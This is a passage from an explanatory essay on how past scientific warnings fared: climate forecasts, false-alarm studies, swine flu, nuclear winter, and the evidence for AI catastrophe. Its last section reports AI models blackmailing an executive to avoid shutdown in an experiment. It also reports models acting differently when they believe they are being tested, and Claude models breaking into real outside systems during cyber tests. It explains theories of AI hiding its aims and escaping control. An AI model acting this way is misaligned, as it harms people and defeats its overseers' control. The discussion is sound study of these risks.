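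Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. Scenario B scored 0.48 on temperature and 0.79 after the correction. Scenario C's score fell from 0.66 to 0.28. Its forcing stopped growing in 2000 while its oceans were still warming in response to earlier emissions, so dividing warming by forcing exaggerated the model's response. One of the projections in the 1981 *Science* paper by Hansen's group scored 0.93 on temperature, the highest of all.

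Some of the oldest models were right partly by luck. Several from the 1970s left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their response too strong. These errors roughly cancelled. Even so, the models forecast substantial warming when most scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. That forecast could only have come from the physics, which supports Schneider's view that the physics was a better reason for concern than the temperature record.

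One of the four evaluators, Gavin Schmidt, worked at the institute that built the 1988 model. The evaluators published their data and code, so critics could check the work.

### What the high sensitivity did

Hansen's 1988 model had a climate sensitivity of 4.2°C, against the IPCC's current best estimate of 3°C. Its effect shows up in what remains of Scenario B's error after the other causes are removed. Between 1988 and 2017, Scenario B warmed about 54% more than the real world, and its forcing grew 27% faster:

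1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21

That leaves an excess of about 21%. Part of it arises because the model's figures are for air temperature everywhere, while observers at sea measure the water, which warms more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimated that this makes model trends look about 7% too high. Correcting for this reduces the excess to roughly 13%.

The model's high climate sensitivity is the most likely reason for the remaining error, though the uncertainties are large enough that there may be no real error left. RealClimate suggested that a sensitivity of about 3.6°C would have fitted better. Although the model's sensitivity was 40% above the best estimate, it produced a much smaller error over thirty years because a more sensitive climate takes longer to finish warming. The high sensitivity would matter more in a forecast for 2100.

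### The claim that the forecast failed

Critics have often judged Hansen by Scenario A alone. The climatologist Patrick Michaels told Congress that the predictions were wrong by 300%. According to RealClimate, he had erased Scenarios B and C from the graph he used. In the journal paper, Hansen and his colleagues called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three" and said that Scenario A must eventually be on the high side of reality.

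Michaels's graph was misleading, but the critics have some excuse for focusing on Scenario A. Hansen described it to the senators as "business as usual", so a listener could reasonably have taken it as his forecast.

A better criticism applies to Scenario B as well. Roger Pielke, who had also written about ozone policy, commented under Gavin Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He did not blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, and thought it irrelevant which scenario Hansen had preferred. Scenario B's temperature forecast was too warm by about half, and anyone who had planned around it would have prepared for too much warming by 2017, but the scenario did fairly well as a test of the model. Much of the argument has come from people using one of these facts to deny the other.

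Temperatures have risen considerably since 2017. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) reported that 2024 was the first year more than 1.5°C warmer than the late 19th century, and that the EU's Copernicus climate service considered it virtually certain that 2026 would be the second. Copernicus gave 2026 about a 20% chance of being at least as warm as 2024. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, put the chance of it being warmer than 2024 at 67%, using an average of six temperature records.

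Both estimates came out in the first week of November, before that month's temperatures were known. November was 2.05°C above the pre-industrial average, the largest excess for any month on record, according to preliminary data in The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). A very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, contributed, and a single month is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

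### What the warning achieved

Hansen got the better models and observations he had asked for in 1988. He and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that the public interest of 1988 led to the UN climate convention of 1992 and a large increase in research funding, especially for a NASA programme of satellite measurements. They credited the extreme weather of 1988 and the attention it drew, so Hansen's testimony deserves only part of the credit.

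The convention committed governments to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no binding limits. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) describes the negotiations that followed. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required emissions cuts averaging 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Governments failed to agree on new terms at Copenhagen in 2009. At Paris in 2015 they adopted a warming limit of 1.5 to 2°C, to be met through voluntary national pledges.

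Emissions kept growing. Fossil fuels produced roughly 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1988, and the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion for 2026. That is 0.4% less than in 2025, partly because the Iran conflict disrupted oil supplies. But emissions from deforestation and other land-use changes rose, so the projected total is 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion. This would be the highest of any year (Katz-Rosene 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*).

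Without these agreements, emissions might have been even higher. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and public policy helped to develop them. Nobody can say how much of that would have happened without the 1988 warning.

Grundmann argued that climate policy lagged behind ozone policy because carbon dioxide was harder to regulate than CFCs, not because the science was less settled. Scientists had studied carbon dioxide for much longer than CFCs. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production and could sell substitutes, which made the Montreal Protocol comparatively easy. Every country depends on activities that release carbon dioxide, and fossil fuels remained hard to replace even though Hansen was right about the warming.

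### The dispute over acceleration

Hansen has since made new claims that other climate scientists dispute. In 2021 he expected the rate of warming to double within 20 years (Berwyn, 2021, *The Rate of Global Warming During Next 25 Years Could Be Double*). In a 2025 paper, he and 17 colleagues wrote that warming since 2010 had been more than 50% faster than the earlier rate of 0.18°C per decade.

Global temperature jumped by 0.4°C in 2023 and 2024. Hansen and colleagues concluded that El Niño explained half of the jump and that a cut in pollution from ships caused most of the rest. Ships' exhaust contains aerosols, tiny particles that make clouds brighter, so that they reflect more sunlight. The International Maritime Organization restricted this pollution in 2020 to protect people's health.

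Other research also finds that warming has accelerated. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf estimate that the planet has warmed by about 0.35°C per decade since 2015, up from an earlier average of around 0.2°C, according to Space Daily's *The danger now is not only that the planet is warming* (2026). Scientists disagree more about the cause. Hansen thinks the shipping rule may have added as much as 0.5 watts per square metre, while Piers Forster and colleagues estimate about 0.1. Schmidt concluded that no combination of known mechanisms explained the recent warmth. Kevin Trenberth, who had traced the 1988 drought to the Pacific, objected that Hansen had neglected water vapour, according to Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025). *Has Global Warming Accelerated*, a scientist's reply on the website Climate Uncensored, attributes such differences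 to the assumptions researchers choose and how they interpret incomplete data.

Hansen's larger claim is that climate sensitivity is higher than the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Hansen and Kharecha, 2025) estimated it at 4.5°C, give or take 1°C, and stated with more than 99% confidence that it was above 3°C. The 4.5°C estimate is above the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C but within its wider range of 2 to 5°C.

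Much of their confidence comes from the last ice age. At its coldest, the earth was about 7°C cooler than before industrialisation, and the forcing was about 6 watts per square metre lower. Doubled carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so

7 × 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 4.7°C

An older reconstruction put the cooling at only 3.6°C, which gives a sensitivity of 2.4°C. Hansen and Kharecha's full estimate of sensitivity was 4.8°C, with a standard deviation of 0.6°C. The panel's 3°C is three standard deviations below that, which is enough for 99% confidence. If the uncertainty were twice as large, the confidence would drop to about 93%. The calculation also assumes that today's climate responds to forcing as an ice-age climate did. Like the 99% of 1988, this confidence figure covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation.

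Scientists cannot determine climate sensitivity from the modern temperature record alone. Hansen and Kharecha calculate that a sensitivity near 3°C reproduces the warming since 1970 if aerosol cooling stayed constant until 2005, but that 4.5°C fits equally well if that cooling grew by 0.5 watts per square metre. If aerosols offset more of the warming than the IPCC estimates, the climate is more sensitive than the 2020 evaluation implied, and the 1988 model's sensitivity of 4.2°C may not have been too high.

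Hansen's success in 1988 is a reason to take these arguments seriously, but it is weak evidence about how ship exhaust affects clouds, which his testimony did not address. Many of the scientists who now disagree with him accept everything he got right then. He has also been wrong, as when he mistook an instability in his model for the start of a runaway greenhouse effect like that of Venus. He now says such an effect could not happen on Earth for billions of years, and in *Runaway Climate* (Hansen, 2026) he wrote that he had "stumbled" over the subject in his first book.

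The 2025 paper by Hansen and colleagues did make a testable prediction, that warming would stay near or above 1.5°C for the next few years, even after El Niño faded. This has held up so far, since Copernicus expects the average for 2023 to 2026 to exceed that level. But El Niño raises temperatures, so the cooler years that usually follow will be a harder test than 2026. If warming stays near 1.5°C in those years too, the case for acceleration will be stronger, but scientists will still need better measurements of aerosols and clouds to tell whether the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC estimates.

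## What studies of many past warnings show

Later evidence confirmed the ozone warning and James Hansen's claim about warming, while the danger of accidents with recombinant DNA turned out to be negligible. Three cases are too few to show how often such warnings are right. Even in a random sample, two correct warnings out of three would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. These three are also not a random sample. People still write about them because they became famous, and a warning is probably more likely to become famous if it comes true.

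### How memory selects warnings

Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings and 10 are right. People remember all 10, and they also remember 10 of the 90 that were wrong. A historian who studies the remembered warnings finds that half were right, although the true figure is one in ten:

10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 50%

10 ÷ 100 = 10%

The historian may have judged all 20 warnings correctly. Studying them more closely would not fix the error, which comes from leaving out the 80 forgotten warnings. Selection can also make the success rate look too low. If a critic of the field collects all 90 failures but only 5 of the successes, the rate appears to be about 5%.

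Warnings about the end of the world are an extreme case, because nobody would be alive to study one that came true. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the five examples its author could find, and none of those projects has ended the world. In the earliest, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

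In *Apocalypse now* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck made a similar point about forecasts of climate apocalypse, which they said are "observed only in their failure". They collected 79 such forecasts made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed uneventfully, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon. Some of these failures do count against the forecasters, because people would have survived to see some of the predicted events, such as the collapse of ecosystems.

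The failed forecasts are weaker evidence against climate scientists as a group, because many of the forecasters were not scientists. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and non-scientists in fewer than half. Forecasts that did not mention uncertainty were easier to find online, so someone who remembers only the most prominent failures will tend to remember the less careful forecasters.

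### Cases chosen because harm occurred

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of case studies. The first, published in 2001, drew twelve lessons from hazards ranging from CFCs to "mad cow" disease, according to the agency's news release, *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002). The agency classed every case in that volume as a false negative, meaning that someone gave an early warning but nobody took preventive action. CFCs fit this description only loosely, because the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole.

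A collection of this kind can show how governments and companies neglect good warnings, but not how many warnings are good, because it includes only cases in which harm followed. The editors knew this and invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples.

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, two former American national security officials, also started from disasters in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied experts whom others had ignored before events such as Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the exposure of Bernard Madoff's fraud. From these cases they derived 24 features to look for, in four groups:

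- **The warning:** for example, it concerns something that has never happened before, or that sounds outlandish.
- **The decision-makers:** nobody is clearly responsible for responding, or the subject is too complex for those who are.
- **The expert:** he or she has proven technical skill, reasons from data, feels personally responsible and may be off-putting.
- **The critics:** they have a professional stake in the existing view, or say that now is not the time.

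Clarke and Eddy then applied the list to seven current warnings, including James Hansen's about sea level. But they did not compare their past cases with ignored experts who turned out to be wrong. If eight in ten neglected experts who were right had off-putting personalities, that trait would help identify other experts who are right only if it were less common among those who were wrong. Anxiety and an outlandish message are probably common in both groups. Technical skill and reliance on data seem more likely to differ between them, although Clarke and Eddy's cases cannot show by how much. The list is more useful for spotting bad reasons to ignore a warning than for judging whether the warning is true.

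### The 88 alleged false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen (no relation to James Hansen) and two colleagues searched instead for regulations that had turned out to be unnecessary. They reported the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Hansen and Tickner described the work in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second *Late lessons* volume.

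The team found 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (a probability of 67% or more) that the risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international expert bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

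| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

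The other three false positives were a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Ozone depletion and global warming were among the 88, and Hansen and Tickner judged both to be real.

Most of the cases came from a few writers who thought that society overreacts to risk. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* named more than a quarter of the cases. Such a sample should contain an unusually large share of false alarms, so four is surprisingly few.

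The team found few false positives partly because it counted a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it, which the ordinary sense of the term does not require. British vaccination rates fell because parents believed the MMR vaccine was linked to autism, and large studies found no link, but the case did not count. The 32 unsettled cases did not count either. Of the 32 other cases, which the team classed as either real risks or false positives, 4 (12.5%) were false positives, compared with 4.5% of all 88.

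In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also challenged the "real" verdicts, objecting that the team had accepted weak grounds for them, such as the lack of a known safe level of exposure or an ambiguous statistical association. He thought even a nonexistent risk could meet these criteria. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but were confident that genuine false positives were rare.

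Their search also missed at least one good candidate, recombinant DNA. The US government imposed rules on the research, and Paul Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", as AI Impacts reported.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that critics had greatly exaggerated how many unnecessary regulations they could name. Hansen and Tickner suggested that regulators rarely impose unnecessary regulations because their procedures are designed to avoid doing so. Regulators who acted on weaker evidence would presumably impose them more often.

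### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. According to one theory, major epidemics came every eleven years, which made 1977 the likely date of the next. According to another, dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed. Every previous new strain that scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic.

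After the leading experts he consulted voted unanimously for vaccination, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to protect the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine. Health officials then noticed that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among them. It affected one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Those rates imply 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated, of which no more than about 40 would have occurred anyway. Officials suspended the campaign in December, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

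Hansen and Tickner thought it "not at all obvious" that the decision had been wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But one member of the federal vaccine committee had proposed a cheaper precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to some accounts, officials discussed this only during a break in the meeting and rejected it because distribution would take too long. Officials also knew of a British experiment in which six volunteers received the virus and four developed symptoms, all minor. The fear of an epidemic was reasonable, but the case for vaccinating everyone immediately was weaker.

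### A list that did not depend on the outcome

The sociologist Allan Mazur chose his cases in a better way, taking 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed as public controversies by 1977. With decades of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book.

That is a success rate of 58%. If the cases were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between about 41% and 75%. But Lawless listed only warnings that had caused controversy, so we can infer little from the rate about warnings that the public ignored. Verdicts on the same warning can also differ. The reviewer called the 1959 scare over herbicide on cranberries false, while Hansen and Tickner classed it as unsettled.

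Mazur found some early signs that distinguished valid warnings from false ones. Valid warnings more often came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They also tended to appear when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity did not help tell the two apart, so heavy publicity was not evidence that a warning was false.

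With only 31 cases, some of these patterns could be due to chance. An important exception in Mazur's own material is Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*. She was a writer with some scientific training who did not work at a research institution, and her book appeared soon after two other famous scares. The publisher's description of Mazur's book says the findings cannot show for certain which of today's warnings are true, although Mazur thought they could help people make informed judgments.

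His first sign does fit the two warnings of 1974, since only the ozone warning came from new research.

### Do experts understate danger?

All these studies concern how often warnings are wrong. James Hansen complained instead that his colleagues were too cautious. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), he recalled testifying in a lawsuit that car manufacturers had brought against California. He had said that sea level would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. A lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed, and he could not, although several had privately told him they were concerned.

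James Hansen thought that what he called the "John Mercer effect" discouraged scientists from speaking out. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. Hansen noticed that other scientists treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative. After Hansen published a paper on warming in 1981, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper. His account is good evidence of what one outspoken scientist experienced, but he admitted that he could not prove the pattern was general.

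He also offered a calculation. If ice sheets added 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that amount doubled every decade, the total by 2095 would be

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm

or about 5 metres. He could not prove that the doubling time was ten years, and the total depends heavily on it. Stokes, Bamber and colleagues (2025), in *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets*, reported that ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica has quadrupled since the 1990s. That is two doublings in roughly 25 to 30 years, which is slower than Hansen assumed. A better test is coming, because in his calculation the ice sheets alone would add 4 mm a year between 2025 and 2035, about as much as sea level now rises from all causes.

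Ball (2007), in *When it's right to be reticent*, defended the cautious scientists. He accepted that Hansen had almost certainly been right in the 1980s about the cause of the warming, but thought he had relied on intuition and "could just as easily have been wrong". Ball wanted scientists to voice such beliefs as individuals but stay cautious when speaking for their field. That would have let Hansen testify as he did in 1988, as long as listeners understood he was speaking for himself. Ball also conceded that too much caution could delay an alarm until it was too late.

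### The evidence for "least drama"

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. The paper reviews earlier comparisons of IPCC forecasts with measurements. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had predicted.

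Brysse and colleagues attributed this to the values of science as much as to outside pressure. Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and their usual statistical standards guard more strongly against reporting a false effect than against missing a real one. The paper cited the debate over the extinction of the dinosaurs as evidence that politics was not the only cause. Some geologists resisted the meteorite explanation partly because it seemed too spectacular, although no industry stood to lose from it.

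In early 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might form there that spring. The chemistry was sound, but late winter was warmer than expected, so the polar clouds that drive the reactions did not persist and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In the unusually cold winter of 2010–11, the Arctic did lose enough ozone to produce a hole comparable to some in the Antarctic.

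The evidence for understatement is mixed and depends on which forecasts are examined. The IPCC's 1990 report predicted more warming than followed. In the 2020 evaluation of older climate models, slightly more projections were too warm than too cool. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of mid-1990s projections with 30 years of satellite data. The projected rise was nearly 8 cm and the actual rise was about 9 cm, although the forecasters had underestimated how much ice sheets would contribute.

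Other climate scientists reject the claim that their field missed the danger. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the Harvard researcher Alexis Berg said climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s. Understatement therefore seems more plausible for poorly understood processes, such as ice collapse, than for average temperature.

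### How panels reach agreement

The IPCC's 2007 report provides the best-documented example. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. Brysse and colleagues, who drew on interviews with the scientists, described four options open to the chapter's authors:

1. They could use the existing ice models and explain their faults.
2. They could present several rough estimates and discuss how credible each was.
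3. They could call their sea-level figure a probable minimum.
4. They could calculate the better-understood causes and assume that the flow of ice would stay roughly constant.

They chose the fourth and projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. They stated what they had left out, but many news reports presented the result as a reduced forecast. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres. Several of the authors said they had made the best judgment they could with the information available. It is too early to know whether their range was too low.

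Two ozone scientists told Brysse and colleagues that they had noticed a similar tendency. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped report the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, who had worked with Rowland on the Arosa record, thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Both men were speaking from memory and knew other parts of the science better than ice sheets.

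Pressure to agree can also favour the more alarming view. In 1976 the swine flu experts agreed unanimously on vaccination, and the proposal to wait received too little discussion. A panel that needs consensus may leave out the minority position, whichever side it is on. Hansen and Tickner recommended that advisers report their disagreements openly, which would help with both missed hazards and false alarms.

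### Nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil fires

One failed forecast can discredit much more of a warning than it tested. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, whose work on nitrogen oxides had prepared the way for the CFC theory, and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated the effects in *Science* in December 1983. Their argument had four steps:

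1. Nuclear explosions would set fire to cities and forests and produce huge amounts of sooty smoke.
2. Much of the smoke would rise high enough to escape being washed out quickly by rain.
3. The soot would absorb sunlight and leave the ground dark and cold.
4. The cold and darkness would destroy crops far from the war.

Sagan and his colleagues calculated that a nuclear war involving several thousand megatons of explosives could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column and left out the heat stored in the oceans. Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the journal paper appeared, whereas Rowland had insisted on publishing in a journal first. In 1986 Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used a three-dimensional model with oceans and found much less cooling. They still expected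 serious damage to agriculture, but thought the most extreme global outcomes very improbable.

Iraq's occupation of Kuwait provided a partial test. In January 1991 Sagan warned on American television that smoke from burning oil wells might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt farming in South Asia. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells, and the last fires burned until November. The effects he had feared did not occur in South Asia.

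Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, who flew through the smoke that spring, reported in *Science* in 1992 that it absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation over parts of the Persian Gulf. The smoke's effects on the global climate were probably insignificant, because the fires produced fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black than expected, didn't rise very high and didn't stay in the air for long. Sagan acknowledged the error in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6°C over the Gulf, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere.

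The fires were therefore evidence against the second step, at least for burning oil wells, and evidence for the third on a local scale. They did not show what a burning city would do. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the wells released about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, or less than a million tonnes over nine months. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes into the upper atmosphere, and in their model the world cooled by 7 to 8°C for several years. The Kuwait result cannot refute that simulation, because Robock's group assumed that the soot had already reached a height that the oil smoke did not reach.

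Later evidence is divided on the second step, whether soot would rise high into the atmosphere. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia entered the stratosphere at about 12 km, and sunlight heated the soot in it, lifting the smoke to 23 km. This shows that smoke can rise this way if it starts high enough. But in 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a regional nuclear war and found that most of the soot stayed too low for this to happen. Modellers still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would go.

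## The evidence behind warnings of AI catastrophe

AI researchers who warn of catastrophe usually mean that AI could kill everyone, or that people could permanently lose control of it. Neither has happened, so the warnings rest on theoretical arguments, experiments on AI models, a few smaller incidents, measurements of how fast AI is improving, and researchers' judgement.

### Why capable systems might pursue the wrong goals

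Developers do not write a modern AI model's goals into its code. They train the model by rewarding outputs they like, and it may learn something other than what they intended. The argument from there to catastrophe has four steps:

1. Training rewards what developers can measure, which is never exactly what they want. A model may therefore learn a goal that fits its training but leads to different behaviour in new situations.
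2. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gains resources and stops people from interfering. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
3. A system that planned well enough would act on this, and might hide its aims from people who could retrain it or switch it off.
4. If the system were much more capable than people, they would fail to stop it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) concludes that danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. The claim about escape is hard to dispute, but the one about goals is less certain, since a more capable model is also better at working out what its developers meant. It could know what they meant and still pursue something else, but nobody has shown that this becomes more likely as models improve.

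Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Conitzer (2026) wrote in November, in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, that this was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, but that the abilities of today's leading models make it seem plausible. Fortune (2026) reported in July that researchers at the leading companies are especially concerned about how it interacts with misalignment, the pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. A misaligned model might pass its flaws on to its successors, and people would have less time to find them in each new version.

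Conitzer also argued that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improvement. If he is right, confident forecasts of either disaster or safety are premature.

Some experts who dismiss the theory may not know it well. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity might explain their lack of concern, but people who find a subject unconvincing are also less likely to read about it.

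### Experiments on AI models

Experiments can show whether models ever behave as the theory predicts. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Although nobody told the models to protect themselves, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

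These results show that ordinary training did not reliably prevent a model from harming someone to avoid being shut down. They do not measure how often this would happen in a real office, because the researchers deliberately ruled out less harmful options and placed the compromising information where the model would find it. Companies have also replaced these models since 2025.

To test the objection that the models were only playing a part in an obviously artificial story, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If the model had been acting out a story, one would expect more blackmail when it treated the situation as fictional. The result also suggests that safety tests may underestimate misbehaviour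 when models recognise them as tests, although a model's stated view of its situation may not determine its behaviour.

Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and described the animals' behaviour in human terms. The criticism applies well to a single alarming transcript, but less to an experiment with many runs in which researchers change one condition and measure the difference. Even in such an experiment, a word such as "blackmail" describes what a model wrote and does not establish that it has lasting aims.

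### Incidents involving real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their assigned tasks recklessly.

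Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which exclude a separate one that UK government testers reported. This matters because concealment is central to the theory. The incidents are good evidence that models can act without authorisation in the real world while pursuing an assigned task, but they are not evidence of a hidden goal.

Four cases are also too few to show that concealment is rare. If models tried to hide their actions in half of all such incidents, the chance of seeing no attempt in four independent cases would be about 6%. If they did so in one incident in five, the chance would be about 41%.

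Anthropic was assessing its own models, which gave it a reason to find harmless explanations, yet it concluded that they had acted recklessly. However, a count of incidents means little without the number of tests in which nothing went wrong, and the damage in these cases was far smaller than the catastrophe scientists have warned about.

### The pace of progress

The pace of AI progress is important to the case for urgency because slow progress would let researchers find and fix failures like these before models become much more dangerous. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the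 speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

This is much better evidence than researchers' impressions of their own productivity. METR (2026) published a survey of such impressions in May and warned that the answers might be too high. An earlier METR study had found that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points. In the May survey, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that result.

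The November assessment has a different weakness. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and much research consists of deciding what the task should be.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. Research can speed up without this happening. The paper distinguishes AI that assists with research from AI that does most of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing improvements with limited human direction.

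A simple example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop each new generation of models. If AI doubles the speed of research once, a new generation arrives every 6 months from then on. If each generation instead halves the time needed for the next, the intervals are 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

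An unlimited number of generations would in principle fit into one year, but the supply of chips and the time experiments take would slow the process well before then. A single finding that research has doubled in speed is compatible with either pattern, so telling them apart would require repeated measurements.

Forecasts of how fast AI will progress can at least be checked quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed predictions for 2025 from people who were mostly worried about the technology. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Their accuracy is a reason to listen to them about near-term progress, but it does not show whether they are right about disaster.

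Concern about AI can also rest on ordinary forecasts of its progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave even odds of it happening by 2028. Both forecasts came before METR's November estimate.

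### What surveys of researchers can show

Surveys can measure how widely researchers share a concern, but not whether it is justified. AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in 2023. It invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half put the probability at 5% or more.

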